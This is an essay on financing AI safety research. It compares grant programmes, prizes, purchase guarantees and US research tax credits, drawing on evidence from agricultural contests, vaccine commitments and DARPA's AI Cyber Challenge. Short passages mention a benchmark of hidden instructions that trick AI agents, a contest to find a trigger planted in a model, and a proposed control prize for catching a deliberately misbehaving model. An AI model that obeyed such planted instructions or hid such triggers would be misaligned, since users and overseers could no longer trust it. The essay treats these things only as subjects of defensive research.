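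Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for research on what happens when millions of AI agents built by different organisations interact. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, applicants could request up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models.

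| Programme | Announced | Size | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | July 2025, expanded February 2026 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million each, with optional computing power |
| Safeguarded AI | Ongoing in 2026 | £59 million | Funding for research teams, mostly on mathematical proof |
| Multi-agent safety call | June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Up to $300,000 or $1 million each |
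| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | July 2026 | $160 million | $108 million outright, $52 million on conditions |
| Tinker safety grants | August 2026 | No total given | Up to $50,000 each in computing credits |

The £27 million those 60 projects share is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution to the Alignment Project. Resolution alone could receive more than four times that amount.

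Howell's results favour many small grants over a few large ones, and she recommends that the energy programme shift money towards small grants. Resolution argues that alignment research needs a critical mass of excellent researchers working closely together with plenty of computing power, because the companies building dangerous systems work that way. A $150,000 grant could not pay for this. But Resolution was too new to have a track record, so Coefficient Giving was betting on the people and the plan. Holding back $52 million limits the loss if the group cannot hire, but none of that money depends on what the research finds.

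Large private grants can also be quick. Resolution got its money six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, while Alignment Project applicants waited about five months after the deadline. That difference matters if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Resolution expects. But an open call like the Alignment Project's reaches people the funder has never met.

Public funding has also been less predictable than it looked. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of the Alignment Project, and the UK AI Security Institute said the round would open that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A mathematician who moved into alignment because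 of the first round may now have to find another funder or return to mathematics.

### When AI companies pay

AI companies contribute to most of these programmes, and critics worry that they will steer researchers towards questions that suit the companies. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the donations to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

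OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how the project selects proposals and only allows more of the approved ones to go ahead. The dates support this, because OpenAI contributed months after applications had closed and so could not have influenced the first call for proposals. The defence would be weaker in a later round, when applicants would know that OpenAI was paying.

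OpenAI also proposes that companies like itself do the research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore theory and unconventional ideas. This division is sensible on costs, but if outsiders accept it, the companies will do most of the research on their own most powerful models, where independent scrutiny is most valuable.

The multi-agent call steers research more openly. According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), three recent papers inspired the call, and the first one listed is by Google DeepMind. The call sets four priority areas, such as building realistic test environments and securing the systems that agents use to identify one another. Google DeepMind says that no single company can solve the problem and that a diverse group of independent researchers will make safety standards more transparent. The company may well be right about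 which problems are coming, since it builds the agents, but an applicant with a good idea about a different risk will have to look elsewhere for funding.

Thinking Machines awards its grants as credits for its own product and limits them to research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company also releases such models. It lists suggested topics, such as safeguards that still work after a model is modified, and says the list is deliberately incomplete. Credits are useful to a university group whose salaries are already funded, but they cannot cover the salary of a new researcher.

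How much steering matters depends on whether company money adds to public money or replaces it. Howell and four colleagues studied replacement by following people who worked on research grants at 22 US universities. When federal funding fell, private funders took over some of the work. The people on those grants published less, especially basic research, and were about half as likely to found a high-tech company, but twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. Private funders often claimed rights to the results, whereas federal funders typically did not.

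That is strong evidence that the funder affects what happens to research, but in the Alignment Project a government institute chooses the projects and companies only help fund them. The danger is greater if governments cut their own grants because companies seem to be dealing with the problem. Funders could reduce it by requiring recipients to publish all their results, including unwelcome ones, and by leaving part of every funding call open to any topic.

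### How to find out whether safety grants work

AI safety funders have published a lot of information about who received money. Manifund's *Trace*, for example, is a public database of AI safety grants. But no published evaluation appears to compare recipients with similar researchers who were turned down, so it is unclear how much of the funded research would have happened without the grants.

The Alignment Project could have provided such a comparison. It rejected 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals, and all the shortlisted applicants had already received help with their plans. Any later difference between similar funded and rejected applicants would therefore reflect the grant more than the advice. A study like Howell's would need the reviewers' ranking to compare proposals just above the funding cutoff with those just below it.

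One round is too small, however. Suppose 19 percent of 60 winners reached some goal and only 10 percent of 41 losers did, the same gap Howell found for venture capital. Even if chance alone had decided who won, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81/60 + 0.10 × 0.90/41) ≈ 0.135,

or about 13.5 percentage points either way. The real effect could be large or zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a nine-point gap, a study would need roughly 240 people in each group. Several funders would have to pool their applicants, or one would have to do so over many rounds.

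A lottery would make the comparison cleaner. Reviewers would fund the outstanding proposals, reject the poor ones and draw lots among the rest. Reviewers may not be able to tell good proposals apart as finely as they think. In Howell's data, reviewers' rankings did not predict commercial success. If safety reviewers do no better among proposals of similar quality, a lottery would lose almost no valuable research.

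The funder would then follow both winners and losers. After a year, it could ask who was still working on safety and whether the losers had found money elsewhere. If most losers had done the same projects with other funding, the grants made little difference. After two or three years, experts who did not know who had won could judge the research, and the funder could check whether any developer had used it. Patents, which both Howell and Azoulay relied on, would be a poor measure because safety researchers usually publish their findings for anyone to use.

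Funders who think AI is moving too fast to wait for the study's results can still award grants on the normal schedule while it runs. Useful results may also come fairly soon, since more than two thirds of the effect on venture capital in Howell's data appeared within two years.

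## When do prizes and purchase guarantees work?

Prizes and purchase guarantees pay only for results. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that this works best when nobody can predict the winner, since otherwise the funder could pay the obvious candidate in advance. Checking a solution should also be much easier than finding one, as it is with a mathematical proof. And entrants need enough money to keep working until they win, which many academics and small nonprofits don't have.

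Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, found widespread advice in the policy literature to use prizes when the goal is clear but how to reach it is not. This is only a rule of thumb, because they found few studies that could test it, and economic theory gives no general answer about when prizes work better than grants.

### How large a prize has to be

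If 20 equally good teams compete for a $1 million prize and one is sure to win, each has a 5 percent chance, so entering is worth $50,000 on average. A team that needs $150,000 for salaries and computing power should stay out if it only cares about the money. The sponsor would have to raise the prize to $3 million to attract 20 such teams, or keep it at $1 million and admit no more than six.

The sponsor could also pay in stages. Suppose 20 teams each spend $10,000 of their own money on a prototype. The best five receive $100,000 each, and the best of those five later wins another $500,000. The total is still $1 million, but each finalist gets $100,000 and a one in five chance of $500,000, worth $200,000 on average. That covers the $150,000 project and leaves $50,000. A new entrant has a one in four chance of becoming a finalist, so entering is worth $12,500 on average, slightly more than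 the prototype costs.

A small group might still refuse to risk its savings at these odds, so Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants. He also thinks a funder whose investments are growing fast can save money by paying later. A commenter on the essay replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. If both expect to double their money in a year, £2 million next year will be worth no more to entrants than £1 million today.

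### Farm machines and efficient cars

The best historical evidence on prizes comes from farm machinery contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compares 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from these contests with British patent records.

The society could check success directly. It tested reapers on farms at harvest time and measured the force needed to pull each plough. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that tied cut corn into sheaves, but the judges withheld the medal because none of the machines worked well enough. A year later they awarded it to an improved machine from the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

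Doubling the prize money in a category attracted about 7 percent more entrants, and each additional medal attracted 12 percent more. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. On average, the cash was only about a third of the price of a single machine, but a winner could advertise the society's approval to farmers.

It is harder to tell whether the prizes produced more inventions, because the society might have favoured fields that were already advancing quickly. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. In those years, an extra medal led to 8 percent more patents in its category, and 18 percent more patents valuable enough that their owners paid a £50 renewal fee. Doubling the cash prize increased patents by less than 1 percent. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century, and the medal's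 effect on renewed patents is less certain once they account for cash prizes. The study is fairly good evidence that prizes can lead to inventions, but weaker evidence that medals work better than money.

Prizes may also attract the wrong inventions. In *Prestige and Profit*, the economic historian Zorina Khan examined several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented work. Inventors with commercially valuable products usually patented them and ignored the prizes. This would be less of a problem for AI safety, where the funder wants to pay for work that customers don't reward.

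Modern prizes are often larger and harder to judge. The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for cars that could travel at least 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and were suitable for commercial production. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) used the contest to compare the theory of prizes with practice. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the prize was worth. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Scientific American reported that one team received $5 million and two others $2.5 million each.

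The entrants' motives help explain this spending. Many told the researchers that they took part for publicity, new markets or fun, and that winning was not a major reason. Fuel economy was hard to judge because a measure designed for petrol engines can be unfair to other technologies. The cars also had to be safe and affordable to manufacture. The organisers eventually split the contest into two divisions and added two races.

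The case study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this engineering would have happened anyway. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that a large prize typically attracts two to ten times its value in private spending, but they did not check the underlying figures, and one is wrong. They cite Brunt and colleagues as finding that development cost three times as much as the prizes, but that figure compares development cost with the sale price of one machine. Sponsors also have to pay for publicity, events and judging. One expert cited in the review estimated that a $50,000 prize could cost $500,000 a year to run.

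### The vaccine guarantee

A purchase guarantee pays for each unit sold, so it suits products that are expensive to manufacture and that many people need. The best-studied example is the $1.5 billion guarantee that donors launched in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccine.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked. Poorer countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year. A company that agreed to supply X million of them for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, earned X/200 of the fund, paid as an extra subsidy on its first doses. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses, which entitled each of them to

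30/200 × $1.5 billion = $225 million.

Linking the money to capacity was important because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2018, the vaccine was reaching nearly half of the target children in the 73 eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues, three economists who helped design the scheme, report that the vaccine saved an estimated 700,000 lives. That is the effect of the vaccine, not the guarantee, since donors might have bought it anyway. The economists acknowledge that they have no valid way to know what would have happened without the scheme.

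The paper's best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international programme, Gavi, bought over a similar period without a guarantee. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage. At the rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines may have differed in other ways that affected how quickly countries adopted them. *Unjournal Evals*, a post about an outside evaluation of the paper, describes such estimates as "spreadsheet empirics".

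Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the purchase guarantee for pneumococcal vaccines in a 2020 report that Kudymowa and colleagues discuss. A pneumococcal vaccine had existed since 2000, so the guarantee gave companies little reason to speed up research. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the money, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Snyder replied that the designers had chosen a vaccine close to market because the main need was for factories.

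Snyder's reply is a good defence of the scheme, but it also means the scheme is a poor test of whether guarantees can speed up research. Advance orders for COVID-19 vaccines are a better test. The US government agreed to pay about $2 billion for 100 million Pfizer doses before regulators approved the vaccine. But in a pandemic, companies could expect huge demand even without a guarantee, and public grants had already paid for much of the underlying science.

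Critics also complained that $3.50 a dose was too generous. Kremer and colleagues calculated that $3.50 was a better price than $2 if the lower price had even a 4 percent chance of driving the companies away, because the harm from lost vaccinations would have far outweighed the benefit of the savings. The exact threshold depends on how donors would have spent the savings. The same reasoning would justify overpaying for a safety product that prevented a very large harm, but only if the product worked.

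### What AI contests have paid for

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams competed to build AI systems that find and fix software security flaws without human help. It is the best-documented large AI contest with a protective purpose, although that purpose was to secure software, not to make AI itself safe.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and seven reached the final. DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million, so they had money to continue. For the final, each team also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The final prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

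The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, so they knew what the systems should find. The teams found 54 (86 percent) and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which is good evidence that their methods worked outside the test. In the semifinal, teams had found only 37 percent of the planted flaws. But language models improved a lot in the year between the two rounds, so the prize may not explain all of the improvement. DARPA's figure of about $152 per task leaves out the prizes and the cost of building the systems.

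A team could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed and up to six for fixing it, and late answers earned half as much. The scoring rules also discouraged guessing. If only 40 percent of a team's submissions on a task were correct, it lost 13 percent of its points for that task. Theori, a security company, had enough points for second place before these penalties but finished third.

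Even so, the ranking was a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Three of the seven systems had severe reliability problems, and two of those probably crashed because one task needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at universities that entered, concluded that a reliable system using standard methods could have finished in the top three.

Contests closer to AI safety have been much smaller.

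| Contest | Entries | Money awarded | How the sponsor chose winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | More than 80 | $55,000 of $250,000 offered | Tests on models, then a panel |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | Experts looking for cases where a proposal fails |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Eight winners | $250,000 | Expert judges |

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could check for this by running the models, but a panel had to judge whether each task was important. Eleven entries won $5,000 each, and none won the $100,000 grand prize. The original measurements were right, but when Google researchers later tested still larger models, performance on six of the eleven tasks improved again.

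The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize was harder to judge, because finding no flaw in a proposal proves very little about whether it works. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wanted a way to train a model to report accurately on things that people cannot check for themselves. For example, if a thief steals a diamond and replaces the security camera's view with a fake picture, the model should report that the diamond is gone, even though it predicts that the camera will still show it. Experts tried to think of a situation in which each proposal would fail, since one failure is enough to show that a method is unreliable. Thirty-two proposals won between $5,000 and $20,000 each for promising ideas, but none solved the problem.

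The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded prizes for new safety benchmarks. One winner, AgentDojo, tests whether hostile instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads can trick it. Judges had to decide whether a benchmark would be useful, and some popular safety benchmarks have turned out to mostly track how capable a model is.

Delaney also mentions a $50,000 interpretability contest from the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The sponsors trained a hidden trigger into a model that anyone could download, and entrants had to identify the trigger. The sponsors knew the answer, so they could easily check entries. Only part of the FICO challenge on credit scoring was as easy to check, because FICO could measure how well a model predicted repayment but people had to judge the explanations.

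Planting a fault in a model is probably the most promising way to make interpretability research suitable for prizes. However, planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The AI Cyber Challenge partly dealt with this by also rewarding teams for finding real flaws, and an interpretability contest could similarly reward explanations of puzzling behaviour in a commercial model.

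### Proposals for AI safety

Delaney's favourite candidate for a prize is technology that checks what the chips in a data centre are doing. The AI Futures Project has argued for modifying data centres so that they can run existing AI models but not train new ones. A sponsor could offer a prize for a working prototype or guarantee to buy a set number of devices.

For example, the sponsor might promise to buy 10,000 devices at $2,000 each if they pass a test in which experts try to get around them. It would spend up to $20 million, but only if a device passed. As with the vaccine, the sponsor should tie the money to manufacturing capacity so that a company could not collect it slowly by making devices in a small workshop.

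Countries wanted the vaccine, but a data-centre owner has no commercial reason to install a device that prevents it from training models. Kremer and colleagues recommend that countries pay part of the price of a new vaccine themselves, which shows whether they actually want a product that meets the technical standard. If no data-centre owner would pay even a small share, the sponsor would probably be left with unused devices unless a law or an international agreement required owners to install them.

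A purchase guarantee is a poor fit for most alignment research. Once someone publishes a better training method, others can copy it for almost nothing, so a single prize would make more sense than paying for each use. Independent safety audits suit a guarantee better, because each one takes time from skilled staff, and an auditing company has to hire them before it knows how many customers it will have.

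Delaney suggests a prize for AI control, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Entrants would use a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one that researchers had trained to misbehave. They would have to reach a minimum level of reliability with limited computing power. He also considers annual prizes for the best alignment papers, and perhaps billions of dollars for whoever solves alignment, but he prefers to reward smaller advances along the way. He thinks AI policy is too subjective for prizes.

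Replying to a copy of Delaney's July 2026 proposals in *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), a commenter named Austin supported more experiments, especially with ambitious purchase guarantees. But he warned that sponsors overestimate the importance of a large prize and underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thought some highly paid essay contests had produced disappointing work, while cheaper ones had found very good writers. This is one person's impression, but it fits the evidence from the agricultural shows that larger cash prizes did not attract more entrants.

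### Can anyone define the target?

The main objection to safety prizes is that entrants will pursue whatever the rules reward, even where it differs from what the sponsor wants. In the supervision contest, as on the R-Judge benchmark, a program could do well by flagging everything, so the sponsor would need to limit false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a 1 percent limit would allow only about ten false alarms among the 990 harmless ones. Even with that limit, entrants might build programs that recognise only the kind of misbehaviour the researchers had trained into the model.

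Prizes in other fields have this problem too. Galasso, Mitchell and Virág (2018), in *A theory of grand innovation prizes*, start from the difficulty of specifying every important technical feature in advance, and note that winners can usually keep patent rights as well. A patent gives a car designer a reason to care about comfort and appearance even if the prize rules mention only fuel use, because a bad car will not sell. If a safety prize's rules omit a danger to people who aren't customers, the market gives developers less reason to address it.

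Sponsors can make cheating harder by keeping the test cases secret, penalising wrong answers and running practice rounds to find faults in the rules. The AI Cyber Challenge's semifinal revealed one such fault. Teams got credit for fixing a software flaw only if their own system had first proved that it existed, which was unfair to systems that were better at fixing flaws than finding them. For the final, the organisers tested fixes against proofs from every team.

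Prizes and purchase guarantees don't help if nobody can define success. Delaney is pessimistic about defining it for alignment, or even for a narrow part of it, and suggests that a panel of experts could judge entries instead. But entrants may then learn to please the experts. For the largest prize he proposes, he would require a diverse group of safety researchers to agree with high confidence that someone had solved alignment. That standard would be hard to game, but it might also be so hard to meet that few people would try to win the prize.

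Another reply is to judge the work later. A commenter under Delaney's essay proposed a $1 billion fund to reward whoever did most to make things go well in each of ten years. Ten different juries would judge each year's work, one to ten years afterwards, and each would award $10 million. By then the juries would know much more about what had helped, and nobody could be sure in advance what a jury ten years away would value. But researchers can't live on an award they might receive years later, so the fund would mostly help people who already had money.

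A well-defined target can still be the wrong one. Delaney notes that interpretability researchers have lost interest in sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. A prize for improving them might have kept people working on a method that the field was abandoning. For now, prizes are better suited to problems with a known answer, such as finding hidden triggers, and to devices that experts can try to break.

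### Do prizes slow innovation?

A company that ignores a prize pays no penalty and has no reports to file. Prizes can help new firms, which need no track record to win. Trail of Bits, a small business, finished second in the AI Cyber Challenge. But a prize can slow other research by drawing people away from it.

The agricultural contests provide some evidence on whether prizes divert effort from other inventions. Of 454 inventors who entered more than once between 1856 and 1872, only 95 switched to a different category of machine, and a prize did not measurably raise the odds of switching. The 2011 working paper concluded that diverted effort could not explain the increase in inventions, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), says that it explains part of the increase. So some of the inventions probably displaced others.

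A safety prize would draw fewer people away from capability research if sponsors limited it to people outside frontier companies, as Delaney suggests. Outsiders are also more likely to care about the money. A $50,000 prize is unlikely to change what a highly paid engineer at a frontier company works on.

Duplication is a more serious cost. How much of it is wasteful depends on how hard the problem is. If each team has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is

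1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each team independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent with five teams, 88 percent with 20 and 99 percent with 40. The first 20 teams add much more than the next 20. If each team had a 90 percent chance, two would be enough to reach 99 percent, and the sponsor would do better to hire one or two directly. In the MIT News article, Murray defends the X Prize on similar grounds, arguing that many attempts are worthwhile when nobody knows what the solution should look like.

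This defence is weaker if all the teams try the same thing. A prize also gives teams a reason to hide useful results from each other, including failures that would save their rivals time. Delaney proposes paying smaller prizes for partial results and interesting failures, on condition that the winners publish them. But contests can encourage collaboration in the longer run. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study in which scientists who took part in DARPA's 2005 race for driverless cars had 31 percent more co-authors a year over the following decade than similar scientists who did not.

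The work a prize pays for could affect the pace of AI more than these costs do. The AI Cyber Challenge made AI systems better at finding software flaws, and DARPA arranged for the finalists to release their systems to the public. A purchase guarantee for devices that prevent training could instead slow AI development. The guarantee would not oblige anyone to install the devices, but it would give governments a practical way to stop a data centre from training new models.

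## Would a tax credit for safety research work?

Unlike a prize sponsor, a government that offers a tax credit only has to define what kind of research qualifies, and companies pick the projects. The main weaknesses are that companies can claim the credit for research they would have done anyway, and that unprofitable developers cannot use an ordinary credit.

### Deductions and credits

A deduction lowers a company's taxable profit. At the US corporate rate of 21 percent, a $100 deduction saves a profitable company $21. A credit lowers the tax itself, so a $100 credit saves $100.

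The difference between a deduction and a credit matters because advocates often describe both as percentages. An informal LessWrong post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggested letting companies deduct an extra 50 percent of a safety researcher's salary. On a $500,000 salary, the extra $250,000 deduction would save $52,500 in tax, the same as a 10.5 percent credit.

An incremental credit pays only for spending above a baseline, so that the treasury does not subsidise research that was already under way. But a badly chosen baseline can remove most of the incentive. Suppose a credit pays 25 percent of any increase over last year's spending. An extra $1 this year earns the company 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by $1. If the company's spending keeps growing, the higher baseline reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. The company gains only the use of 25 cents for a year,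 which is worth about 2 cents at an interest rate of 10 percent.

### What US law already gives

American AI developers already get two tax breaks for research. One is section 174A of the tax code, *Domestic research or experimental expenditures*, which lets them deduct the cost of research in the year they pay for it and counts all software development as research. Congress restored this immediate deduction in July 2025, and the Joint Economic Committee notes that it now applies only to research done in the United States.

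Section 41 adds a tax credit in two versions. The regular version pays 20 percent of research spending above a base amount. The alternative pays 14 percent of research spending above half of the company's average research spending for the previous three years.

The real rates are much lower, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) explains. In the regular version, the base amount must be at least half of current spending, and for nearly every company it is exactly half. A company that spends $100 million therefore gets 20 percent of $50 million, or $10 million, and each further dollar of research earns it 10 cents. A flat 10 percent credit on all research would cost the same and give the same incentive.

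In the alternative version, an extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now but raises the company's average for the next three years. The company keeps

14 − 3 × (14 × 0.5 ÷ 3) = 7 cents,

or about 8 cents after allowing for the fact that the losses come later. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, puts the average effective rate of the two versions at 8.2 percent. It concludes that the credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit would be, although Congress designed it to reward increases.

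Safety and capability research qualify for the U.S. research tax credit on the same terms. The U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* requires that the work involve experimentation and aim at a new or improved function, or at better performance, reliability or quality. Training a model to write faster code improves its performance, just as training it not to delete a customer's files improves its reliability. Since developers spend much more on capability research, it receives most of the subsidy.

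Some of the credit's exclusions may affect safety research more than other research. The credit does not cover routine quality-control testing, research after commercial production, social science, or research funded by someone else. If a developer keeps testing a released model for dangerous abilities, or studies how the model affects lonely users, some of that work may not qualify.

The law does favour one field, energy. A company gets a 20 percent credit on payments to a nonprofit energy research consortium that has at least five unrelated funders, none of which provides more than half the money. Payments to universities, small businesses and federal laboratories for energy research also count in full, while other contract research generally counts at 65 percent.

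Congress could copy this arrangement for AI safety. A developer that paid $10 million to a safety consortium would save $2 million in tax. The IRS could check a payment to an outside group much more easily than it could sort a developer's engineers into safety and capability staff. The limit on each funder's share would also make it harder for one company to control the research.

### OpenAI's request

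In June 2026, OpenAI asked the US Treasury to change a 1989 rule that determines when companies can claim the research credit for rented computers. Under the rule, someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be away from the company's premises, and the company must not be its primary user.

The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* explains that when Congress narrowed the credit for rented equipment in 1986, it kept it for computers because small businesses could not afford to buy them. The rule suited the mainframes of the time, which many customers shared through terminals. Today a company may rent computing power without knowing which machines it is using. Neither Congress nor the Treasury has defined "computer" or "primary" for this credit.

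AI developers often reserve large blocks of chips in other companies' data centres, so they might count as the primary users of those chips. In Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), Andrew Leahey, who teaches tax law at Drexel University, supports changing the primary-user rule. He argues that it was meant to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves, whereas developers may reserve chips for security or performance. He would let a company claim the credit if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment, but not if the company bears the risk that the hardware will lose value.

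RTTNews reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, and that more than $10 billion of it was linked to services from Microsoft. If $10 billion of rented computing qualified, the credit would be worth about $820 million at the average effective rate. That is an upper estimate, because some of those services may not have been computing for research in the United States.

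A credit for safety research would probably be worth much less than a change to the rental rule. Suppose OpenAI spent 6 percent of its research budget on safety, similar to the share of research computing that Anthropic uses for safety. That would be about $1.15 billion, and a 25 percent credit would be worth about $290 million. Since most rented chips are used for capability work, changing the rental rule could subsidize capability research more than a new safety credit would subsidize safety research.

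In 2025 OpenAI also suggested extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to the construction of AI data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). At that rate, a $1 billion data centre would receive a $350 million credit, the same amount as a 25 percent credit on $1.4 billion of safety research.

### A 25 percent credit for safety research

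In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the simpler of the two main proposals for a safety credit. It would give frontier developers a credit worth 25 percent of their spending on eight kinds of research, including alignment, security, data privacy and fairness. The credit would expire after ten years, so that Congress would have to review whether it worked.

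A developer could claim the credit only if it spent more on this research than it had the year before. It would also have to publish its findings and keep an up-to-date public safety framework describing how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks, so they could meet this condition with little extra effort, and it would probably not change much.

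Axios reported in March 2025 that the group was about to lobby Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget package. The group expected lawmakers to accept a financial incentive more readily than new rules for the AI industry. Congress passed the package in July without adding a safety credit to section 41. The U.S. Code's amendment history for that section lists only a change to the wording that defines which research expenses qualify.

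Haykel illustrates the proposal with a fictional developer called Matrix, which has a pre-tax income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25 percent credit on that spending would save Matrix $10 million in tax. But Haykel calls the $10 million "the tax-exempt portion" of its income, and exempting $10 million from a 21 percent tax saves only $2.1 million. On that reading, the 25 percent credit is equivalent to a credit of about 5 percent. A bill would have to specify whether the $10 million is a credit or an exemption.

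The baseline makes an even bigger difference. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million last year, so its safety spending has grown by $1 million.

| What the law pays for | Tax saved by Matrix | Cost per dollar of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all $40 million | $10 million | $10.00 |
| $10 million of income exempt from tax | $2.1 million | $2.10 |
| 25% credit on the $1 million increase | $250,000 | $0.25 |

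Haykel says the growth condition ensures that the credit rewards new investment instead of subsidising existing research. But his example applies the 25 percent credit to the full $40 million, of which $39 million is existing spending. The condition determines whether Matrix gets the credit, but not how much of its research the credit covers.

That gives companies an incentive to manipulate their accounts. Matrix would get nothing if it spent $39 million again, but $9.75 million if it spent one dollar more. Relabelling a single engineer's salary would be enough to qualify. Chinese manufacturers did something similar when a tax cut depended on reaching a threshold.

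Matrix could also change the timing of its spending. If it spent $40 million every year, it would never qualify, but if it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, with the same average, it would qualify every second year and collect $15 million each time.

A credit on only the increase in safety spending would be much cheaper, but it would still pay for a lot of growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer's research budget doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion while safety stays at 6 percent of it. Safety spending rises from $60 million to $120 million, and a 25 percent credit on the increase pays the company $15 million even though its priorities have not changed.

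Safety's share of the research budget would be a better baseline for an industry growing this fast. The developer in this example would then earn nothing for staying at 6 percent. If it raised the share to 7 percent, it would spend $140 million and get 25 percent of the extra $20 million, or $5 million. A fixed share would also keep this year's spending from raising next year's baseline. The regular research credit sets a precedent by using a fixed percentage of a company's sales to calculate the base amount. But a developer could meet a share target by reporting a smaller total research budget, so auditors would have to check both the safety spending and the total.

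### Credits for buyers, and taking the money back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose a more ambitious use of the tax system. They argue that "tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable." Their plan would offer a credit for safety research and incentives for customers to buy secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

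Their 2025 draft would give the credit for spending on alignment research, interpretability, tests of resistance to attack and staff training in secure design, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it. The draft favoured starting with broad categories that the tax office could verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would benefit capability research. This is a reasonable way to start, but broad categories also make it easier for companies to relabel other work as safety research.

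The credit for buyers would work like the tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances. Arbel gives the example of a 10 percent credit on the price of using a certified AI model. A business that spent $1 million a year on such a model would save $100,000. The certificate would cover properties that customers may not otherwise pay for, such as safeguards against misuse.

Arbel's best argument for this credit is that it could influence foreign developers, whom a US research credit would mostly not reach. He writes that Korean appliance makers and Japanese car companies redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. A Chinese or French AI developer would similarly have to meet the US standard if it wanted American customers to get the discount.

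But a buyers' credit could be very expensive. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, a 10 percent credit for all its customers would cost $4 billion a year, roughly 14 times the estimate above for a 25 percent credit on its safety research. Most of the money would go to customers who would have bought the service anyway.

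The standard would also be hard to set. If every leading model passed, the credit would subsidise the use of AI. That would speed up adoption, and the extra sales would give developers more money for capability research. If only one or two passed, their makers would gain a real advantage, but the government would need tests that distinguish a safe model from one that is just more capable.

Under the draft, a developer would have to repay its tax benefits if its systems caused a significant safety failure. This would give companies that claim the credit another reason to prevent failures, but it could also discourage them from claiming it. Suppose two developers have the same accident, and one has claimed $100 million in safety credits while the other has claimed none. Only the first would have to repay anything, even though it probably did more safety research.

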